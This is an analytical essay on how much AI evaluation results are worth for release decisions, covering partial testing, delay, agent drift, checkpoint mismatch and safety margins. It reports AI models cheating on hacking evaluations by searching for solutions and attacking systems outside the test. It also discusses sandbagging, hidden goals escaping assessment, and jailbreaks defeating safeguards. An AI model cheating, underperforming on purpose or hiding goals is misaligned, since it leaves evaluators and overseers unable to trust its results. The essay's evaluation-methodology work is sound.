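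The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Comparisons also fail when the bias differs between models, as it did when Sol cheated more than its predecessors.

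The best check on a biased test is evidence that is unlikely to share its flaws, such as records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of roughly three hours on this work, whereas Astra reached a working week on METR's tasks, more than ten times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks dramatically overstate what AI can do in practice. METR itself says its tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

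However, the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one for a release decision. An attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so hacking may be more like METR's tasks than like open-ended research. It took both measurements to show that the answer depends on the kind of work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that used another kind of evidence. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot measured how much a model helps a person, so its result doesn't depend on estimates of how long people take without AI. However, it covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

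Comparing scores across tests can also help reveal deliberate underperformance. Anthropic searched transcripts of Opus 4.6 for signs of it and found none, but conceded that it could easily have missed subtle cases. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the release, suggests that the correlation between scores on related tasks is a better safeguard. A model that held back on one dangerous subject would have to hold back consistently on everything related to it, or the low score would stand out.

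Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 combined four kinds of evidence: simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of real use, and outside testing. None found dangerous hidden goals. METR explains in its review that the argument also depends on a separate claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. If that claim were false, all four kinds of evidence could have missed the same hidden goals.

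## What is lost when only part of the risk has been tested?

An evaluation can be accurate and still leave part of the danger untested, as SecureBio's shortened biology assessment of GPT-6 Astra did. Such a gap may matter little or make every other result worthless, depending mainly on how much harm the untested danger could do and on what the developer would do without any results.

### Two risks and one decision

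Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a model. There is a 5% chance that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, causing a loss of 200, and an independent 5% chance that it would enable serious cyberattacks, causing a loss of 40. Releasing it without any evaluation results has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.05 × 200 − 0.05 × 40 = −2, so the developer should hold it back.

Perfect test results would have these values:

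- **A biology result alone is worth 7.6.** The model is biologically safe 95% of the time. The developer then releases it and expects 10 − 2 = 8, because the cyber danger is still unknown.
- **A cyber result alone is worth 0.** Even if the model is safe on cyber, the untested biological danger cancels the whole benefit of release.
- **Both results together are worth 9.025.** The model is safe in both respects 90.25% of the time, and the developer then gains 10.

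The cyber result is worth nothing alone but adds 1.425 once the developer has the biology result, just as Test B had value only after Test A. The value of a missing result therefore depends on which other results the developer already has. An evaluator with time for only one of these tests should choose biology. If it has time for both, it should still start with biology, because it can then skip the cyber test for any model that fails the biology test.

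A developer that treats an untested danger as absent can do worse than one that ignores its test results. After a clean cyber result, such a developer would expect to gain 10 from release, but the true expected gain is 0. If the biological danger would cause a loss of 400, each such release would lose 10 on average.

### The value of partial perfect information

The 7.6 and the 0 are both values of partial perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning one uncertain quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain. Health economists use this measure to decide which research to fund. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give a formula for it. With b for what the developer learns, c for what it doesn't, and the other symbols as before, the formula is:

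Value of partial perfect information about b = E[max E(u(a, b, c) | b)] − max E[u(a, b, c)]

The calculation works like the one for sample information, except that the developer learns b exactly instead of seeing a test result. The answer is an upper limit on the value of any real test of b alone.

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three things that determine this value: how uncertain the quantity is, how strongly it affects the payoff, and how uncertain the decision is. In the example, the two dangers are equally likely, so the biology result is worth more only because the biological harm is larger. The third factor explains why the cyber result's value is so sensitive to the biological risk. If the chance of biological danger were 4% instead of 5%, the cyber result alone would be worth 1.9.

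The quantity b can also be a group of quantities. Jackson and colleagues estimate how many strokes cleaner traffic would prevent, and they group four numbers that describe the effect of pollution on health because any new study would provide information about all four. A developer can likewise group dangers that a single test would provide information about.

Dangers may also be correlated. Suppose each danger still has a 5% chance, but 80% of the models that are dangerous in one way are also dangerous in the other. A clean cyber result is then strong evidence about biology too, and the value of having only the cyber result rises from 0 to 7.5. If the developer already had a biology result, the cyber result would add only 0.3. But a developer would need evidence of such a correlation before relying on it, since AISI has found large differences even between areas of hacking.

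### Results that need each other

Two results are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme example of complements that amounts to guessing whether two coin flips match. Seeing one coin doesn't improve the guess, but seeing both gives the answer.

Whether two results are complements or substitutes can depend on the decision, as *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows with an abstract example. Here, if the loss from the biological danger were 100 instead of 200, the developer would release the model if it had no test results. The cyber result would then be worth 1.75 alone and 1.425 after the biology result, so the two would be mild substitutes rather than complements.

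The difference grows with the number of risks. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) lists four risks that developers who sign the code must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being present, and a developer gains 10 by releasing a model with none of them. The table shows how the developer's expected payoff changes with the number of perfect results it plans for.

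| Risks tested | Each danger would cost 200 | Each danger would cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (hold) | 6.00 (release) |
| One | 0 | 6.65 |
| Two | 0 | 7.22 |
| Three | 0 | 7.72 |
| All four | 8.15 | 8.15 |

When each danger would cause a loss of 200, three perfect results are worth nothing, but adding the fourth makes the set worth 8.15. A regulator that counted three of the four results as 75% coverage would badly overestimate their value. When each danger would cause a loss of 20, each result adds some value, but a little less than the one before.

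The Shapley value is one way to divide credit between results. It averages what a result adds to every combination of the others. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this method to information used by people and AI systems. In the two-risk example, the Shapley value is 8.3 for biology and 0.7 for cyber. These values could help an institute split a long-term budget, but an evaluator choosing its next test needs to know what that test would add to the results it already has.

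Some gaps are harder for outsiders to fill than others. In a study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers did, but that only developers could report authoritatively on matters such as the origin of their data. A disclosure rule is therefore likely to add most where only developers can supply the result.

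### One risk, tested over part of its range

Testing can also be incomplete within a single risk. An evaluator may have many tests for moderately dangerous hacking skills and few for the most dangerous ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this situation in three steps:

1. They place all levels of danger on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. A model's true level is hidden.
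2. They give each level a detection rate, which measures how readily the tests reveal that a model can reach that level. Tests for levels above the model's true level always come back negative.
3. They take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of the model's danger. The estimate can be too low but never too high.

If the true level is y and the detection rate at level u is r(u), the chance that the estimate is x or lower is:

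F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

The integral adds up the detection rates between x and y. The estimate is x or lower only if every test in that range misses, and each extra stretch of testing multiplies the chance that they all miss by a number below 1.

Bova and colleagues set a danger threshold at level 5 and let the true level rise by one with each step of AI progress. They compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. They then reduce testing in both programmes, lowering the detection rate to 0.1 for levels above 6.

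| | Stronger programme | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: expected lag in detecting the crossing | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Constant rate: chance of never detecting it | close to 0 | just under 10% |
| Thin above level 6: expected lag | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Thin above level 6: chance of never detecting it | about 10% | about 40% |

The last column comes from the formula. At a constant rate of 0.5, the weaker programme accumulates 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 between levels 5 and 10, and exp(−2.5) is about 8%. With thinner testing, it accumulates only 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is about 41%.

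The weaker programme's lag appears to improve, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though its testing has become worse. The lag counts only detected crossings, and thinner testing turns many late detections into misses. Judging a testing programme by its speed therefore also requires knowing how often it misses a crossing altogether.

These simulations are illustrative, and their rates do not describe any real programme, but they show how a gap in testing can affect a decision. The running example has a single 10% chance of danger. If dangerous models are at level 10 and safe ones are below 5, the weaker programme is worth 7.4 with a constant rate and 0.9 with thin testing at the top. If dangerous models are only at level 6, the programme misses 61% of them in both cases and is worth nothing.

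Moving the tests to the top of the scale instead would give a developer little warning that its models were approaching the threshold. When Bova and colleagues swapped the rates so that most testing was above level 6, the expected lag grew by about one step and the estimates below the threshold became much too low. The researchers recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers. This seems sensible, although the best split depends on detection rates that nobody has measured.

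### False positives and the single scale

Tests may exaggerate a model's danger. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the tactics included searching online for solutions and attacking systems outside the test, and that cheating could make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, so evaluators can't correct for cheating by assuming that more capable models do it more.

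False positives are especially damaging when the estimate is the highest level detected, because a single one is enough to raise it. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests above a model's true level and each has a 1% chance of a false positive, the estimate has an 18% chance of being too high. If results carry over from one model to the next, as Bova and colleagues assume, the error would persist. An evaluator can reduce the problem by manually checking any run that sets a new highest level.

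A later paper on a related problem, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), simulated a sudden acceleration in AI progress and measured how long it took to detect from benchmark scores. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The detection method also raised false alarms fairly often, so it is better suited to prompting an investigation than to settling a decision.

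Using a single scale is a larger simplification, because biological and cyber dangers have no natural order, and a model may become dangerous through a combination of moderate abilities, such as long-term planning and deception. Separate scales make complete coverage harder. A developer that ran the weaker constant-rate programme on four independent risks would have a 29% chance of missing at least one crossing if a model reached the top of all four scales.

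No published work appears to test the model against real evaluations. Bova and colleagues considered using reports from METR and Apollo Research but found it hard to extract detection rates from them. Evaluators usually report how often an AI system succeeded at a task, which doesn't show how often the same test would miss a system that has the ability.

### Results with safeguards on or off

Testing a model only with its safeguards on, or only with them off, also leaves out part of the risk. Tests with safeguards on show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, while tests with them off show what it could do for someone who got past them. Evaluators often run the second kind of test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to answer every request.

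Suppose a model in the running example is dangerous only if it has both a dangerous ability and weak safeguards. There is a 25% chance of the ability and an independent 40% chance of weak safeguards, which gives the usual 10% chance of danger. The table shows the value of perfect results of each kind. In the last column, one in ten safeguards that pass the test later fails, for example because someone finds a new jailbreak.

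| Results in hand | Safeguards stay as strong as tested | One in ten later fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on only | 6.0 | 2.85 |
| Safeguards off only | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Both | 9.0 | 7.5 |

A developer with only the safeguards-off result holds back capable models that have strong safeguards, while a developer with only the safeguards-on result holds back harmless models that have weak safeguards. If safeguards have a 10% chance of failing later, that risk is too high for a model with a dangerous ability. The safeguards-on result then loses more than half its value when used alone and adds nothing to the safeguards-off result. The safeguards-off result keeps its value because it identifies models that would be harmless even without safeguards.

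Later failures are a realistic concern because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the effort required varies widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some types of malicious request. A safeguard that takes weeks to break may still stop most attackers, so test results are more useful when they include the effort required as well as whether the safeguard broke.

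If the developer lets people download the model, users can remove its safeguards through further training. A safeguards-on result is then worth nothing for the release decision in this example, while the safeguards-off result is still worth 7.5.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what each combination of results would justify:

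| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe to release, but stronger safeguards are needed before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe as an online service, if the model itself is kept secure | Stronger safeguards are needed before any release |

One evaluation used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough for the models to answer, to estimate the ability of four models that were current at the time. Some of the questions were then turned into 39 openly dangerous requests to test the models' safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. The two models would have looked equally risky from their ability scores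 alone, while refusal rates alone would have made o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which complied about as rarely but scored only 45% on chemistry.

With 39 requests, the gap between 50% and 15% is too large to be noise, but the action it would justify depends on the pass marks. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) sets these at no more than 60% on chemistry and 20% compliance, and describes them as arbitrary. If 80% on chemistry were acceptable, all four models would pass on ability, and only the refusal test would reveal GPT-4o's weak safeguards. The chemistry score was also a stand-in, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards.

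Outside evaluators often face that limit. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that safeguards on a public product can hide a model's full ability, and that limits on use can prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. They argue that better access would reduce misses and false alarms. Evaluators can test a model without its safeguards, and without seeing inside it, if the developer provides a helpful-only version and turns off its filters.

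Partial testing can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. AISI ran its hacking tests with the developer's cyber filters off, and noted that companies don't offer such models to the public this way. The results help with planning for theft of the model or a new jailbreak, but they don't show how often an ordinary user could get the same help.

Requiring both kinds of result can be unnecessary for a single decision, because one convincing reason to believe a release is safe may be enough. In the example, once a reliable test shows that the model has no dangerous ability, the refusal rate cannot change the choice. Bowen and colleagues respond to this objection that the refusal rate still has value for later decisions, because it helps the developer prepare for a more capable successor. They also acknowledge that a helpful-only version creates its own security risk, and that their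 approach addresses misuse by people more than models with harmful goals.

The EU's Code, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a developer to give the Commission's AI Office a report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. The developer must also test its safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks. The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version has to explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the comparison. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion without the results needed to check it.

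## How quickly does a result lose value through delay?

In the running example, a three-month delay removes between 30% and 59% of a test's value, and a longer delay can remove all of it. The result loses value because the developer has to decide before it arrives or because the system changes after the test.

### Results that arrive after the decision

So far the example has treated all payoffs as if they came at once. To measure the effect of delay, we can spread them evenly over ten months, after which a newer model replaces this one. A safe model in public use then gains 1 a month and a dangerous one loses 20. We also assume that the developer puts the chance of danger at 3% instead of 10%, so it would release the model without a test. Its expected payoff from doing so is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7, or 0.37 a month.

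By the earlier formula for a developer that would otherwise release, a result from Test A that arrives before release is worth:

0.03 × 0.8 × 200 − 0.97 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.8 − 0.97 = 3.83

With the test, the developer's expected payoff is therefore 3.7 + 3.83 = 7.53.

Now suppose the result takes three months, but the developer can withdraw the model at any time. The developer should release the model immediately, since each month of use is worth 0.37 on average, and withdraw it if it fails the evaluation. The result then affects only seven of the ten months, so it is worth 0.7 × 3.83 = 2.68. This is 1.15 less than an immediate result would be worth, because the delay allows 1.44 in harm that an immediate fail would have prevented, but also 0.29 in benefits from safe models that a false alarm would have held back.

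If people can download the model, the developer can't take it back. A fail in month three then changes nothing, so a result that arrives after release is worth nothing. The developer can use the test only by waiting for it. After three months, seven months of payoffs remain, and releasing only after a pass gives 0.7 × 7.53 = 5.27. That is 1.57 better than releasing at once. Waiting t months pays as long as

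7.53 × (1 − t/10) > 3.7

which holds for up to about 5.1 months.

The table compares these two cases with the earlier one, in which the chance of danger is 10% and the developer holds the model until it sees a pass.

| Result arrives after | Releases by default, can withdraw | Releases by default, cannot withdraw | Holds by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3.83 | 3.83 | 4.10 |
| 1 month | 3.45 | 3.08 | 3.69 |
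| 3 months | 2.68 | 1.57 | 2.87 |
| 5 months | 1.92 | 0.07 | 2.05 |
| 7 months | 1.15 | 0 | 1.23 |

A result loses a tenth of its starting value each month in the first and last columns, and about twice as much in the middle one. A developer that holds a model back by default loses value because waiting leaves a safe model less time in use before its successor replaces it. If the model would stay useful for ten months after release, whenever that was, waiting would only postpone the gain.

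### The value of keeping the choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who could develop or preserve a piece of wild land. Only preservation kept both choices open, because development could not be undone. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more later should develop the land only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by enough to outweigh losing the chance to use the new information. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

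Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value. In the release example it is 2.68, which is what Test A adds over the last seven months if the developer has not yet released the model. Waiting three months gives up 3 × 0.37 = 1.11 in expected payoff. The net gain is the 1.57 in the table, so the developer should wait, even though immediate release has a positive expected payoff. A developer that can withdraw its model gets the same 2.68 without giving up the 1.11.

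How long it is worth waiting for a result depends heavily on the initial guess about the chance of danger. If that chance is 1%, waiting for Test A is worthwhile for only about three weeks, because the test is less likely to find anything and each month of release is worth more. If it is 4.5%, waiting is worthwhile for about nine months.

The maximum wait also depends on the model's useful life and is always about 51% of it for these payoffs. If a successor ended a model's useful life after ten weeks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the maximum wait would be about five weeks, still longer than outside evaluators usually get. It would be somewhat longer in practice because many customers keep using older models for a while.

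The assumption that harm comes evenly over time also matters. If a dangerous model did all its damage in the first month, withdrawing it in month three would prevent none of it, so the developer should treat the release as irreversible. If attackers needed three months to learn how to misuse the model, a result in month three would be as useful as one on release day.

Waiting has the option value Arrow and Fisher describe only if a useful result is on its way and would arrive whether or not the developer releases the model. Some information comes only from use, so a developer can't get it while withholding the model. Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped a hospital find a security flaw before attackers did, releasing it a month later doesn't undo the attack.

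### A rough result now or a better one later

Delay and error both reduce a result's value, so a developer can work out how much of one to accept to avoid the other. Test B, which catches only half of dangerous models, is worth 2.03 in this version of the example if its result is immediate. If the developer can withdraw the model, Test A is the better choice as long as its result takes less than 4.7 months.

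A test that was never wrong would be worth 6.0 on release day, but if it took more than 3.6 months, it would be worth less than an immediate result from Test A. If the developer could not withdraw the model, that limit would be 2.2 months.

Running both tests can be better than choosing between them. If the developer acts on Test B at once, then releases or withdraws the model according to Test A's result three months later, the pair is worth 3.29, compared with 2.68 for the late Test A alone. The difference is three months' share of Test B's value. Test B's result stops affecting the decision once Test A's arrives, because the developer should release a model that passes Test A even if it failed Test B. This supports AISI's practice of starting with quick automated tests, provided the developer treats a quick pass as temporary and the slower work goes ahead whatever the quick result.

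### How long a result on a deployed agent lasts

A deployed system, or the way people use it, can change after evaluators test it. This change is called drift. Zhang and Esposito measured drift in Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches against a checklist of nine areas, such as conversation structure, delays and sound quality.

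Their model treats the agent's reliability as a hidden quantity that moves by a random amount each week. If q is the variance of that weekly movement and P is the variance left just after a test, the variance s weeks later is

P + q × s

The standard deviation is the square root of this, so uncertainty grows quickly at first and then more slowly. A result becomes uninformative about a change of size D when the uncertainty reaches D, which happens after

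s = (D² − P) / q weeks

The largest change observed around a deployment, meaning an update to the live agent, was 0.20 standard deviations on the overall score. Excluding the dates of known deployments, the score's weekly movement was 0.086. Ignoring P, the error remaining in the last test, the horizon would be 0.20² / 0.086², or 5.4 weeks. Including P shortens it to about five weeks. After that, a firm that had stopped testing could no longer tell whether a change as large as 0.20 had happened.

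The 95% range is 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give only a rough estimate of the weekly movement, and the formula squares that estimate. The score changed mainly in a few jumps. The largest came in late May, when the firm had logged no deployment, so its own records would not have revealed the date. Once the researchers allowed for that jump, the remaining data were consistent with no drift. A result on this agent therefore stayed roughly right for a while and then abruptly became wrong, rather than losing a little accuracy each week.

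Zhang and Esposito could not establish what caused the late-May jump. The firm may have made a change it didn't log, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing the version name. The people using the agent had also changed, with software jobs growing from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Any of these three changes would make an old test result a less reliable guide to how the agent behaves now.

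The overall score also did not reflect the most serious problems. It rose after a deployment in April, even though critical failures, such as sound and picture falling badly out of sync, became more common. The estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. After 12 weeks without a test, the uncertainty about this rate would be 2.9 percentage points, so the firm could not have told whether the rate was closer to 2.5% or 6.3%.

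### When the measuring stick changes too

Retesting helps only if the old and new scores are comparable. Two of the reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored interviews from the same batches. That gap is larger than the agent's total improvement over the five months (0.53) and about four times the largest deployment effect.

The stricter reviewer joined in May, as the agent was improving. The raw scores therefore showed almost no trend, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the scores adjusted for the reviewer rose by 0.102 a month. A firm that compared raw averages would have concluded that months of repairs had not improved the agent.

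Subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's scores would not have solved this, because the gap between the reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations for delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 for conversation structure. The reviewer who was stricter overall also flagged critical failures in fewer interviews (2.0%, compared with 5.0%). The researchers could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because both reviewers had scored the same batches, and they recommend building this overlap into every round. The same applies to AI graders, since a new version of the grading model is in effect a new reviewer.

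### How often to retest

More frequent testing costs more but leaves less time for drift. Zhang and Esposito derive an interval that balances the two. Let c be the cost of a round of testing, h the number of weeks between rounds, and k the weekly loss for each unit of variance in the estimate. If each round measures the agent precisely, the variance from drift averages q × h/2 over the interval, so the cost per week is

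c/h + k × q × h/2

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best interval:

h* = √(2c / (k × q))

Suppose a round of testing costs 2 and k × q is 0.25. The best interval is then √16 = 4 weeks, and testing and drift each cost 0.5 per week. If drift were four times as large, or mistakes four times as costly, the best interval would halve to two weeks.

Errors in the testing interval raise the total cost fairly little. In this example, testing every two weeks or every eight would raise the total weekly cost from 1 to 1.25. The 95% range for Zara's weekly movement is 0.041 to 0.180. If a firm set its interval using the middle estimate and the true figure lay anywhere in that range, its total cost would be at most about 29% above the minimum. A developer can therefore set a sensible schedule from a rough estimate of drift, even if it can't predict how long any one result will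 stay valid.

Zhang and Esposito had no figure for the loss from acting on a wrong estimate, so they don't calculate a best testing interval for Zara. Their formula also assumes this loss grows smoothly with the error and that the firm can make repairs freely. Neither assumption holds for a model close to a capability threshold, where a small change can have serious consequences, so such a model should be tested more often. After a deployment, a firm also shouldn't wait for the next scheduled round of testing, since it knows in advance that the agent will change.

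A study of one interviewing agent at one firm can't show how quickly results on other systems become outdated. An agent whose developer records every setting and uses a fixed snapshot of the model would probably drift less than Zara, and one with rapidly changing users might drift more. The study also measured interview quality rather than dangerous abilities, so a regulator that used it to require new safety tests every five weeks would be relying on an interval with no known connection to the risk.

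The study doesn't show how much benefit evaluation caused either, because the firm evaluated the live agent throughout and there was no comparison group. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which suggests the measured improvement was real but doesn't show that testing produced it.

Reviewers' pay for the programme averaged $7,806 a month. By September, candidates were filing 428 fewer interview tickets a month than expected from the May pattern. If each ticket cost the firm $100, the programme would pay for itself if it caused 18% of that drop, but it is unknown whether it caused that much.

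Faster results might not have helped much. Reviewers typically signed off a score about a week after the interview, and new findings came roughly every two weeks, but the firm updated the live agent only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm had more findings than repairs, although the pattern would look the same if it bundled many repairs into each update.

### Results from an earlier checkpoint

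A result can be out of date on the day of release if evaluators tested an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a third of the models that are dangerous at release became dangerous only during training after that checkpoint. Test A examined those models while they were still safe, so it raised an alarm for only 10% of them. Its sensitivity to danger in the released version drops from 80% to 57%.

The table shows how this affects the value of Test A when its result is ready by release day. In the last row, the developer also runs a quick comparison of the two versions, which detects half of the late changes and raises no false alarms.

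| | 3% chance of danger (releases by default) | 10% chance of danger (holds by default) |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the final version | 3.83 | 4.10 |
| Test on the earlier checkpoint | 2.43 | 0 |
| Earlier checkpoint plus quick comparison | 3.33 | 2.43 |

The mismatch between versions removes about a third of the result's value for a developer that would release the model by default. It removes all of the value for a developer that would hold the model by default, because a pass is no longer reliable enough to justify release. Even an imperfect comparison between versions, like the one Anthropic made for Opus 4.5, restores much of the lost value.

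A test of the final version matches the released model more closely than a checkpoint test, but it takes longer. If there is a 3% chance that the model is dangerous, testing the final version is worth more than the checkpoint result as long as it takes less than 3.7 months when the developer can withdraw the model, or 1.9 months when it can't. Evaluators actually get much less time than either limit, so with these payoffs it is better to test the final version. The case for doing so would be weaker if less changed between versions or if the model had a shorter useful life.

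Delay also affects worrying and reassuring results differently. Further training usually adds ability, so an early checkpoint's high score on a test of dangerous capabilities remains a good reason for concern, while a low score becomes less reassuring with each week of training. The opposite can happen with tests of behaviour and safeguards, because developers often wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint may therefore fail a refusal test that the release version would pass.

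### How safety margins grow with lag

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a developer or regulator uses results on the last model to make plans for the next. If ability doubles every d months, the newest models may have outgrown a result that is t months old by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, during a three-month delay. Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards in place before any of its models has a time horizon of 40 hours. If its results are always three months old, it should act when they show about 24 hours. With a two-week delay, it could wait until they showed about 37 hours. This calculation doesn't apply to a single released model, whose training has stopped, although better tools and prompts can still make that model more capable.

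Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations serve the same purpose as such a margin.

The doubling time is itself an uncertain result that can go out of date. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, and at 197 days for its full record since 2019. The estimate for models since 2023 had been 165 days on an older set of tasks, so changing the tasks shortened it by about a fifth. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several growth curves predicted held-out data on four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Four months is therefore a reasonable figure for recent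 years, but it may already be too long.

The margin has to cover measurement error as well as delay. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in human task times, which is larger than the factor of 1.7 for three months of progress. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. To cover both factors, the developer in the example would have to act at a measured horizon of about 10 hours instead of 24. If the measurement later proved accurate and up to date, the developer would have imposed the safeguards almost eight months early. Faster or more accurate tests would allow a smaller margin, so the developer would not have to act as early.

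A factor of 1.7 also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so a margin in that range gives almost no protection. Above 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length corresponded to similar increases in difficulty. The margin is therefore more meaningful for thresholds measured in hours, at least up to the roughly 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure.

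Progress on real work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict. OpenAI's figures still show substantial growth at lower success rates. Its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At a fixed success rate around that level, task length had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which implies a margin of at least 1.35 for a three-month delay.

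Which trend applies depends on the danger. A developer worried about hacking should use the faster trend, since an attacker may need only one success. A danger that requires an AI to work for days without a serious mistake may follow the slower one.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a reason to make margins larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

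The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

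This index isn't a time horizon, so the speed-up may not carry over directly. If it did, a four-month doubling time would become two months:

| Doubling time | Result 2 weeks old | Result 3 months old | Result 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (METR's full record) | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| 4 months (recent years) | 1.08 | 1.68 | 2.83 |
| 2 months (twice as fast) | 1.17 | 2.83 | 8.00 |

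The margin for a three-month delay would rise from 1.7 to 2.8. To keep it at 1.7, the developer would have to get its results in six weeks instead of three months. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the margin for a three-month delay would be between 2.0 and 4.8. A two-week-old result would need little extra margin at any of these speeds.

METR thought the speed-up could continue. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. As better models speed up work on their successors, a doubling time estimated from past data will tend to be too long. METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

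The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in wider abilities. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

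Public results would have given a weaker signal. An earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A regulator without access to internal results may therefore need a larger margin than the developer, because its results are older and lead it to underestimate how quickly they go out of date.

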